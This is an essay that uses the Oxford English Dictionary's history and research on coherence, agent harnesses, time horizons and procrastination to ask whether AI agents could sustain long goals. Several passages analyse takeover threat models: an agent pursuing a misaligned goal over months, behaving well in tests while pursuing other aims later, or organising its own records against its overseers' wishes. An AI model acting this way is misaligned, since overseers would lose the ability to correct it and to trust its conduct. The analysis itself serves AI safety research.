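# How people with limited coherence complete long projects, and whether AI agents could do the same

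## The question and the background it needs

People forget things, put work off and change their minds, but they still finish projects that take decades. Habits, written records, division of labour and organizations that outlast their members help them do this. AI systems also lose track of long tasks. If similar help can make up for that, they might be able to pursue a goal for months or years, including one that nobody meant them to have.

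The Oxford English Dictionary is a well-documented case of people completing a long project. Under the contracts of March 1879, its editor, the schoolmaster James Murray, was to produce 6,400 pages in four volumes within ten years, and he planned to keep teaching during that time. Peter Gilliver, a later editor of the dictionary and its historian, writes that the work took nearly five times as long and ran to over 15,000 pages. The first instalment came out in 1884, five years after the contracts, and stopped at the word *ant*, according to Oxford University Press's *Happy Anniversary to the Oxford English Dictionary* (2011). The last came out in 1928. Hertford College, Oxford, in *OED1's completion*, puts the whole project at seventy-odd years, counting from the first idea in the late 1850s. Three chief editors died before it was finished: Herbert Coleridge in 1861, Murray in 1915 and Henry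 Bradley in 1923.

The trouble had started well before the contracts. The Philological Society, a learned society in London, formed a committee in 1857 to collect words missing from existing dictionaries, but soon decided that it wanted an entirely new dictionary. In May 1860 Coleridge, the first editor, reported that he confidently expected to publish a first part in about two years. He wrote that he would have named an earlier date if not for contributors who "promise anything and everything, but postpone performance indefinitely". He died the next year, aged thirty. His successor, Frederick Furnivall, was energetic but had many other commitments. *OED1's compilation*, from Hertford College, Oxford, says that nobody supervised the project properly and it nearly stalled.

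Volunteer sub-editors had each taken charge of a letter of the alphabet, or part of one, and of the paper slips on which readers copied out quotations. *FJF's notebook*, a commentary by Hertford College, Oxford, on one of Furnivall's address books, traces what happened to several of these collections. The novelist Charlotte Yonge sent back the slips for N in sacks. Furnivall mislaid them in his crowded house and wrote to ask whether she had ever sent them. Responsibility for H had passed to a man who gave up collecting when his eyesight failed, and the slips were in his summer villa in Florence. The sub-editor for Q had moved house, assumed the project had come to nothing and left his papers behind in Leicestershire. The slips for words beginning with *Pa* ended up in a stable in County Cavan, where most of them were used to light fires.

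The people who worked on the dictionary after 1879 also had failings. Bradley, who joined Murray in the 1880s and stayed for thirty-four years, was a brilliant philologist and notoriously slow. Hertford College, Oxford's *Bradley, Henry* quotes a senior official at the Press as saying that he "did retard the Dictionary", though the official thought the quality of the work might make up for it. The project still relied partly on its earlier slips, but the arrangements had changed a good deal since it had nearly stalled. A publisher now had a contract and kept pressing for copy. Murray had settled the details of policy and style in the early years, and the three editors who later joined him, each with his own stretch of the alphabet, matched their work to his as closely as they could. Murray had edited about half of the dictionary when he died, and the others finished it thirteen years later.

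This is one successful case, and historians are less likely to write about dictionaries that nobody finished. The arrangements around Murray don't fully explain the success, because he was also unusually steady. He often worked 80 or 90 hours a week and kept this up into his seventies. Gilliver thinks that perhaps only a sense of religious vocation sustained him. The arrangements also didn't catch every mistake. The slips for the word *bondmaid* fell down behind some books, and the first volume went out without it. *The Time the Oxford English Dictionary Forgot a Word*, from Mental Floss, reports that Murray was still complaining years later that at least thirty people had seen the work at various stages and none had noticed the omission. The case shows only that forgetting, delay and death made the dictionary very late but did not stop it.

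### A reassuring argument and a reply

A common fear about advanced AI is that a system with the wrong goal will pursue it for a long time and against resistance. One reassuring argument is that AI agents lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, and any plan to gain power over people would be a very long task, so they are unlikely to carry one out. The reply is that people also lose track on long tasks, but finish them by other means. If AI agents can use those means too, the weakness of a single agent is less of a protection than it seems.

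In March 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein put forward a more ambitious version of the reassuring argument. The argument just given depends on a weakness of present models that better ones might not have, but he proposed that the weakness grows with intelligence. Coherence is, roughly, the degree to which an agent's actions over time serve the same goals instead of undoing one another. From his own observations and a small survey, he suspected that more intelligent entities are less coherent. The usual story of an AI takeover assumes the opposite, that a very intelligent AI would be supercoherent, his term for behaving much more coherently than any human or human institution. He concluded that building very capable AI is unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a single wrong goal, and he expected more familiar harms, closer to industrial accidents or misinformation.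 He also found some comfort in the fact that an incoherent system would be visibly unreliable at every stage of its development, while a coherent one with a subtly wrong goal could seem cooperative until it turned on people.

The reply appears in the same post, in a list of ways his conclusion could mislead. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to become more coherent, and added, "Perhaps this is what humans do when they form mission-driven organizations." If so, he thought, intelligence and coherence rising together would be a warning to researchers that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become possible.

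The remark is a conjecture, and he offered only the example as evidence. It also treats two kinds of improvement as one, though the dictionary's history shows they are separate. An entity that examines and corrects its own behaviour becomes more coherent itself, but when a person joins an organization, the organization may become more coherent while the person stays as forgetful as before. Bradley, for example, was still slow after he joined the dictionary. An observer who looked for the warning sign by testing only single AI models for rising coherence could therefore miss a well-organized group of incoherent models.

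Sohl-Dickstein partly recognized this earlier in the post, where he speculated that an organization's internal rules might help many people pursue a more coherent goal than any of them could alone. He therefore suggested that engineers should perhaps build frameworks in which many models work together, and put less effort into making individual models more powerful. This suggestion fits awkwardly with his conclusion, because if such frameworks work for useful goals, the incoherence of the individual models no longer gives much assurance about harmful ones.

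His definition of supercoherence is also very demanding. A system that kept to its goal only as well as the dictionary's staff kept to theirs would fall well short of it but could still sustain a project for half a century. Showing that AI will not become supercoherent therefore leaves open whether it could become coherent enough to be dangerous.

### Agents, context windows, sessions and harnesses

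A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next action. An agent writing a computer program may repeat this loop many times.

Everything the model uses at a given step must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. This includes the instructions, the record of earlier steps and the contents of any open files. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported in a post on harness design that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills, and that some start to wrap up their work too early as they near what they treat as the limit. The software around the model can replace older text with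 a summary, known as compaction, so that the same agent continues with a shortened history. It can also clear the window and start again.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. The next session begins with no memory of the last beyond what was written down. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a team of programmers who take turns on one program, each of whom starts without remembering anything the others did. When Anthropic's engineers asked a model to build a large web application this way, they saw two typical failures. Sometimes the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had been done and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. The other failure came later in a project, when an agent saw that much had already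 been built and declared the job finished.

A harness is the program, files and rules around a model that start its sessions, store its records and check its work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word more narrowly, only for the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests to use tools, and calls the stored log of events the "session". In the wider sense, a harness does roughly for an agent what the contract, slips, style rules and publisher's reminders did for a lexicographer.

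The comparison is imperfect because an agent's memory is much worse than a forgetful person's, while its records can be far better. The people who worked on the dictionary remembered their work from one day to the next. Murray remembered thirty-six years of it, and when Furnivall asked about the missing N, even Yonge could answer that she had put everything into sacks and returned it four or five years before. A new agent session remembers nothing of earlier ones. However, a harness can store an exact log of everything an agent did, and the Victorian sub-editors left nothing comparable. If a long task makes that log too long for the context window, the model or the harness has to select what the next session will read. *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is difficult to know in advance which parts later steps will need.

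### The agent, the system around it, and who builds the system

Three questions are easy to confuse here, and evidence on one of them can look like evidence on another.

How coherent an agent is on its own depends on the model and can change quickly. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 so persistently stopped work too early that they built their harness around restarting it with an empty context window. When they moved to the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem had largely gone and the restarts were no longer useful. They concluded that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. A failure in one model is therefore weak evidence that later models will fail in the same way.

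Is a system that contains the agent coherent? The same model can give very different results depending on the system around it. In one trial, an Anthropic engineer asked Opus 4.5 to make a program for designing simple video games, once with a single agent and once with a harness in which separate agents planned, built and tested. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. With the harness, they did. The harness run cost over twenty times as much. The comparison rests on one run of each kind, judged by the person who designed the harness, so it can't show how large the effect is. Still, the difference between a game that works and one that doesn't is hard to attribute to the judge's taste. On a larger scale, *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which Claude built a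 compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, over roughly 2,000 sessions. The result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The project was too large for any single session, just as Murray's was too long for him to finish in his lifetime.

Could an agent build such a system for itself? Success inside a harness does not answer this, because in these cases people designed the harness. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, used a similar method to have Claude write software for cosmology, and he advises scientists to spend most of their own time on the instructions that state what the project must deliver. He drafted the plan with Claude, and the agent could edit the instructions as it worked, but he chose the goal, the standard of accuracy and the existing program against which the agent was to test its work.

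The reassuring argument depends heavily on this last question. If agents keep to long goals only inside systems that people build, then people choose the goal, can read the files and can stop the sessions. An agent with a dangerous goal of its own would have to set up its records, checks and division of work without that help, and perhaps against the wishes of the people in charge. Humans did work out such arrangements for themselves, but slowly. The Philological Society's dictionary project went through about twenty years, two editors and many lost slips before it had an arrangement that worked.

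## What coherence means and how it has been measured

Several properties could count as coherence, and four come up repeatedly: having consistent preferences, making the same errors on every attempt, staying on one task for a long time, and having all one's parts serve one purpose. An agent can have one of these properties without the others, but researchers have measured some of them and called each one "coherence".

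### Four meanings of the word

Decision theorists usually take coherence to mean consistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking of drinks. A trader could charge him a little for each swap, and after three swaps he would have the drink he started with and less money. Economists call this a money pump. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave.

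One objection is that any behaviour fits some set of preferences; the assistant may just like that sequence of purchases. Grace answers that coherence depends on what the agent really prefers, which may differ from what an observer infers from its actions. She compares two couples in parked cars. The first couple are enjoying the rest, while the second are stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple's conflict gives them a reason to change something.

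A thermostat has consistent preferences, if it has any, because temperature is the only thing it could rank. People's preferences are not quite consistent. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no single way of valuing the prizes. A large company may be even less consistent. In another of her examples, a company cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, and tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its main business the next.

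A system that makes the same error on every attempt is wrong but coherent in this sense. A thermostat that reads two degrees too high, for example, leaves the room too cold every day. A person can make both consistent and inconsistent errors, such as misspelling one word the same way for life and making typing mistakes that are never the same twice. One could test a company by sending the same complaint to many branches. The errors are consistent if all the branches misapply the same rule, and inconsistent if the answer depends on which clerk opens the letter.

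A thermostat stays on one task for decades, though the task requires no memory and has no end point. People can concentrate for a few hours and return to the work the next morning. Companies can keep a project going for longer than anyone's career, but they also drop projects when management changes.

In one sense, coherence means that all the parts of a system serve one purpose. A thermostat has few parts that could conflict, but a large company's sales staff may promise customers a product that its engineers have decided to drop. In a person, the conflicting parts can be the same person at different times. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, described someone who makes a commitment, abandons it and then makes it again, without ever learning from the record. This sense is the closest to the definition used here, which treats an agent's successive actions as the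 parts.

### A survey of 60 entities

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 evidence that more intelligent entities are less coherent came from fourteen scientists he knew, who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, so no rater could make the two rankings fit a theory about how they were related. He then averaged the rankings.

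Within each main group (living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. At the same rated intelligence, machine-learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. But comparisons between groups were unreliable, since at least one rater, having no other way to compare them, ranked every organization above every individual in intelligence.

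The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the trend was strong enough to hold despite this disagreement, but he called the survey a pilot and warned that the raters might have understood the question differently. His wording made different interpretations likely. He asked how well a single fixed goal would explain the entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat does very well on the first two because its goal is so simple, while a company with many complicated goals does badly on them even if its departments cooperate perfectly.

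The way the organizations were chosen is a further problem. One participant, who did not rate anything, listed institutions that came to mind, and an institution may become notable by being intelligent, coherent, or both. A commenter on the survey pointed out that such a list can show a negative correlation that does not exist among organizations in general. Suppose there are 100 organizations, 25 with both qualities, 25 with only intelligence, 25 with only coherence and 25 with neither, so that the two qualities are unrelated. If nobody has heard of the 25 with neither, a list of the rest contains 50 intelligent organizations, half of them coherent, and 25 unintelligent ones, all of them coherent. Intelligence then appears to go with incoherence.

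The same commenter doubted that this explained the result for animals and plants. He thought raters had probably called an animal or plant coherent when a simple description predicted what it would do. A dry oak tree in a box will not pull a lever to get water, but it does so few things that it never seems to contradict itself. The survey is reasonable evidence of how some scientists use the word, but weak evidence about whether clever organizations undo more of their own work than stupid ones.

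### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Sohl-Dickstein then worked with other researchers on a test that did not depend on opinion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

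error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias, so it scores 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 100, so the error is all variance and it scores 1. A model that alternates between 104 and 112 has an average answer of 108. Its squared bias is 64 and its variance is 16, so variance makes up 16/80 of its error and it scores 0.2. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers split error into bias and variance using a version of this method that works on probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

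This measurement is meant to distinguish two ways AI might go wrong. If a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, its errors would show up as bias. Errors that were different and senseless each time would show up as variance, and any harm they caused would look more like an industrial accident.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions meant to reveal unsafe attitudes. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

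The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that happened to run longer than the median had markedly more inconsistent errors than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

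Model size had no such regular effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, but that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

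A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was small compared with the rise in inconsistency when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

Combining several attempts helped much more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and bias did not change. For the model that alternates between 104 and 112, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 16 to 4 and leave the squared bias at 64. Total error would fall from 80 to 68, and error-incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.06.

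Averaging a model's attempts is a small example of how an arrangement around a model can make up for its inconsistency. But averaging leaves the consistent part of the error, so if the model leans towards a wrong goal, combining its attempts will make the group lean that way more reliably. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, since an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back to the start and try again. They expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect to averaging.

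### What the critics objected to

The paper's abstract concludes that future AIs may sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure can't support this conclusion because it leaves out how often the system is wrong. He imagined a system with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. It is almost never wrong, but nearly all of its small error is variance, so it scores close to 1 and counts as extremely incoherent. A rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. He saw no reason to feel safer about a very capable system just because it scored as incoherent.

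He also thought that the paper assumed away a system that behaves well during testing and pursues other aims later. Such a system would make few errors in the tests, and people could not infer its aims from how consistent those errors were. Another commenter noted that in some games the best strategy is to vary one's moves at random, so a perfect player could count as incoherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion open, whatever "incoherent" means.

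A co-author of the paper replied to RobertM and accepted part of this. He wrote that calling the property "coherence" had caused much confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt resemble one another. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence", describe its relation to intelligence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. The paper's revised abstract also uses the narrower term, but keeps its conclusion about misaligned goals.

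At least one person in the same discussion defended the paper. He argued that a very competent system with a wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Failures that come mostly from variance are therefore some evidence against such a system, although he would have called the evidence extremely weak. He also considered a system that picks a goal at random on each run and then pursues it competently. That seemed unstable to him, because a system that lost track of what it was doing yesterday would be liable to pick a different goal today.

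This last step matters for long projects, but it holds only if the system keeps no records. An agent that wrote its goal in a file on the first day could read it on the second. Twenty such agents might choose twenty different goals and be scored as incoherent, even if each kept its own goal for months. Other tests are needed to show whether an agent keeps to its goal within a single attempt, because comparing separate attempts can't show this.

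### How long an agent can keep going

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is designed to measure persistence separately from skill. It follows a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AI models lacked the ability to keep a task going over a long time, which they needed as digital co-workers. The test puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine, where each job is very simple. An agent that can do each job should be able to go on doing them, but over long runs the agents' performance often deteriorated. Since the jobs did not become harder, this is better evidence of a failure to stay on a task than a wrong answer to a difficult question would be.

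The test is now mainly of historical interest, since it dates from early 2025. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the business to a simulated year, and a version called Arena has several agents compete with one machine each, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind. Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online stores. In all such tests, the money left at the end is weak evidence of why an agent did well or badly. An agent may go broke because it forgot an order, or because it remembered everything but set foolish prices.

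The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times to get the length of each task. An agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

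A model with a time horizon of about two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes in one estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

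In 2026 the figures reached the limit of what the test could measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of them.

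Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

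The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human workers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and the tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of an experienced professional's ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the chart badly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can complete.

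The exact hours are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which the horizon doubles changed by less than 10% in every version he tried. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

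The horizon measures coherence only indirectly, because an agent may fail at a ten-hour task either by losing track of what it was doing or by not knowing how to do one of the steps. METR does try to choose tasks that require keeping track of earlier work. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is to find the faults in a complex system where each repair reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

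By this standard, much of the Oxford English Dictionary was a collection of short tasks, because one person could write the entry for a word while someone else worked on the next. Keeping the style uniform across half a century was harder to divide. An agent with a horizon of a few days could therefore contribute to a project of many years if someone divided the work into short enough tasks, but we could not tell from its horizon alone how much it could contribute.

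### Good coordination and large-scale coordination

In the discussion of RobertM's critique, one commenter distinguished two senses of "coherence". He proposed the term "relative coherence" for how well something coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together at all. He thought Google was probably less coherent in the relative sense than it had been with fewer than ten employees, although it was far more capable.

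A company of ten may waste little effort because everyone knows what the others are doing. As it grows, departments duplicate work, compete for money and misunderstand one another, so its relative coherence falls. But it can take on projects that ten people could not. If 90% of the effort of ten people goes in the same direction, the company gets the work of nine, whereas a company of a thousand gets the work of four hundred even if only 40% of its effort does.

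Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this in 2023, when he wrote that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity could therefore become more effective while becoming less coherent. He thought experiments should settle how the gain in capability and the loss of coherence balance. His survey could not settle this, because raters judged how consistent or self-undermining an entity was, and the instructions for rating intelligence were to ignore how effectively the entity used it.

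The fear that AI systems might pursue a dangerous goal over a long time depends more on their absolute coherence than on their relative coherence. Another commenter noted that an intelligent agent may have good reason to leave its internal conflicts unresolved if it gains more by pursuing what it wants. Such an agent could overpower a less intelligent one that wasted nothing. Humans have this kind of power over most animals, and the conflicting aims within human institutions have done little to protect the animals.

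## Why people drift from their plans, and how commitments and habits hold them

One person's resolve isn't enough to complete a long project, because people often fail to do what they have decided to do. *Implementation Intentions*, a research summary on a US National Cancer Institute website, reports that people carry out 53% of their good intentions. Even this figure may overstate the effect of intentions, because many people who intend to exercise next month already exercised last month and might have continued regardless of what they intended.

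Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour, but only about half as much as it changes the intentions themselves. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened intentions in some people and not in others, to find out what the intention itself contributes. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but outdid only about 64% of them in behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

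People also expect to finish sooner than they do. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 55.5. Only 30% of all the students met their best estimate. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished even by that date.

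The estimates were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did. A supervisor who multiplied each one by 1.6 would have been about right on average. The students could have made a similar correction themselves, but people who predict their own progress tend to imagine how the current job will go and ignore how earlier jobs went. When they remember an earlier delay, they blame it on something that won't happen again, such as a visit from the in-laws. In a later experiment in the series, Buehler and his colleagues told participants to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the optimism disappeared. People who predicted when someone else would finish overestimated the delay.

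An optimistic forecast can take people off course indirectly, by making delay seem safe. Someone who thinks a two-month job will take one month sees no danger in starting it next week. The bad estimate doesn't itself change the person's goal. Coleridge was wrong to allow two years for the first part of the dictionary, but he was still working towards the same goal.

Steel's 2007 review, *The Nature of Procrastination*, defines procrastination as voluntarily delaying something one intends to do while expecting to be worse off for the delay. By this definition, Bradley's slowness on the dictionary was procrastination only if he was also putting the work off. Steel cites estimates that almost half of college students procrastinate consistently and suffer for it, and that 15 to 20% of adults procrastinate chronically. These figures come largely from self-reports, but the tendency they describe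 is stable. In one study, 281 people took the same questionnaire ten years apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.77.

Steel also combined 691 correlations between procrastination and its possible causes. People put off tasks more when the tasks are unpleasant and when the reward is far away. Those who procrastinate most tend to be impulsive, distractible or doubtful of their ability to succeed. Anxiety and rebelliousness were only weakly linked to procrastination.

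### Present bias

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that on the morning of 1 April many would put the work off and accept the extra hour. They call this present bias, a tendency to give more weight to the earlier of two moments as it gets closer.

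Real choices show the same pattern as this thought experiment. *Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which people chose among 24 films, some easy entertainment and some more demanding. When choosing for the same evening, 66% took an easy film. The share fell to 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that.

Economists often describe present bias with two numbers, beta and delta. If u₀ is how good or bad today will be, u₁ tomorrow, and so on, a person values a plan today at:

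u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Delta is ordinary impatience, which makes a reward count a little less for each day it is delayed. Beta is a further discount on everything that isn't happening now. If beta is less than 1, the present gets extra weight, so a person's preference between two plans can change just because time has passed. This never happens if beta is 1, because only ordinary impatience remains. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* used this kind of discounting to explain why people might want to restrict their own future choices about money.

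Crawford works through a case with exercise, though any unpleasant job would do. The job costs 6 units of discomfort on the day and brings benefits worth 8 afterwards. Beta is ½ and delta is 1, so everything after today counts half. On Monday the person values the options like this:

do it today: −6 + ½ × 8 = −2

do it tomorrow: ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1

never do it: 0

On Monday, she prefers to do the job on Tuesday and sincerely plans to. But when Tuesday comes, doing it that day is again worth −2 and doing it on Wednesday is worth +1, so she puts it off. The same happens on Wednesday. Every day she would rather do the job the next day than not at all, so she never decides against it, but she never does it.

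The example assumes that she doesn't foresee this. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she believes that her future self will share her present preferences, and sophisticated if she correctly predicts that it won't. In Crawford's case, foresight alone isn't enough to get the task done. A sophisticated person knows on Monday that she won't do it on Tuesday, but she would still rather never do it than do it on Monday. She would, however, give up something on Monday to commit herself to doing it on Tuesday.

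Foresight makes more difference when the loss from waiting grows. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better every week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. The reward for the report is the same whenever it is written, and beta is again ½. On the first Saturday, a naive person compares a loss of 3 now with a loss of 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. She goes again on the second Saturday, when she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, when she compares 8 with half of 13. On the last Saturday she has to write the report and miss the best film. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday.

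A sophisticated person reasons backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would give in and miss the best film. On the second Saturday, she would count that as a loss of half of 13, or 6.5, which is more than the 5 she would lose by working that day. So she sees the first film and writes the report on the second Saturday, after a delay of one week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when the unpleasant part comes first, even a very small present bias can severely harm a naive person, because many small delays add up, while a sophisticated person with the same bias loses little.

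The prediction about foresight has not held up well in at least one direct test. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) classified participants as sophisticated or naive and gave them a tedious task to do on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. The method of classifying people was new, which may explain the result. Still, the evidence that people put things off is much stronger than the evidence that self-knowledge cures it. Impatience also doesn't explain every delay. Steel found that doubt about one's own ability was a strong predictor too, which beta doesn't represent.

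### Intentions that resist being reopened

The person in Crawford's example asks herself every morning whether to do the job today. She might do better if she had already settled the question. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that settling such questions is much of what intentions are for. A desire is one consideration among others, and a person can want to fly home on Sunday and also want to stay. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman holds that once she intends to fly home, she treats the matter as settled and bases her further reasoning on that decision.

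An intention of this kind is usually part of an incomplete plan. It raises further questions, such as how to get to the airport, and rules out some answers. If she has also arranged to meet a friend in the afternoon, she can't take the afternoon limousine, so she only has to choose between a taxi and a bus later on. Bratman thinks people need such plans because they don't have time to work out everything at the moment of acting, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with themselves at other times.

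Plans don't work if people reopen them at every opportunity, so intentions have to resist reconsideration. Bratman's example is someone who has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might prefer a concert, but reconsidering takes time, and her other arrangements may depend on the theatre. It can be reasonable for her to go in, even though it would also have been reasonable to change her mind if she had reconsidered.

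People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on what Bratman calls habits of reconsideration, which lead them to respond to some changes and ignore others, and he judges these habits by their long-term results. He mentions writing a book, where an author can justify the early sacrifices if she knows that she doesn't give up at every difficulty and can therefore expect to finish. Other people are also more willing to make plans with someone who keeps to them.

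Bratman allows one exception. A person should reconsider her plan if she would obviously do better to abandon it, even after counting the time and effort of rethinking it, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment. Present bias complicates this exception. On Tuesday, it seems obvious to the person in Crawford's example that she would rather wait until Wednesday. If she has noticed that every day seems like this, she has a special reason to distrust that judgment, and Bratman's rule would let her keep to Monday's plan. A naive person would reconsider because she hasn't noticed the pattern.

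Bratman discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka about how firm an intention should be. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill but not kill her. A machine reads her mind to check, and the money arrives in the morning, before she has to drink. By the afternoon she has nothing to gain by drinking. If she can foresee that she won't drink, she can't intend to, and she gets no money. Another philosopher, Edward McClennen, recommends being a "resolute" chooser, who adopts a policy of carrying out such plans, and so gets the money and drinks the toxin. Bratman disagrees because he thinks a reflective person can't justify the policy by its good results and then ignore the plainly bad result of following it this time.

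### If-then plans and habits

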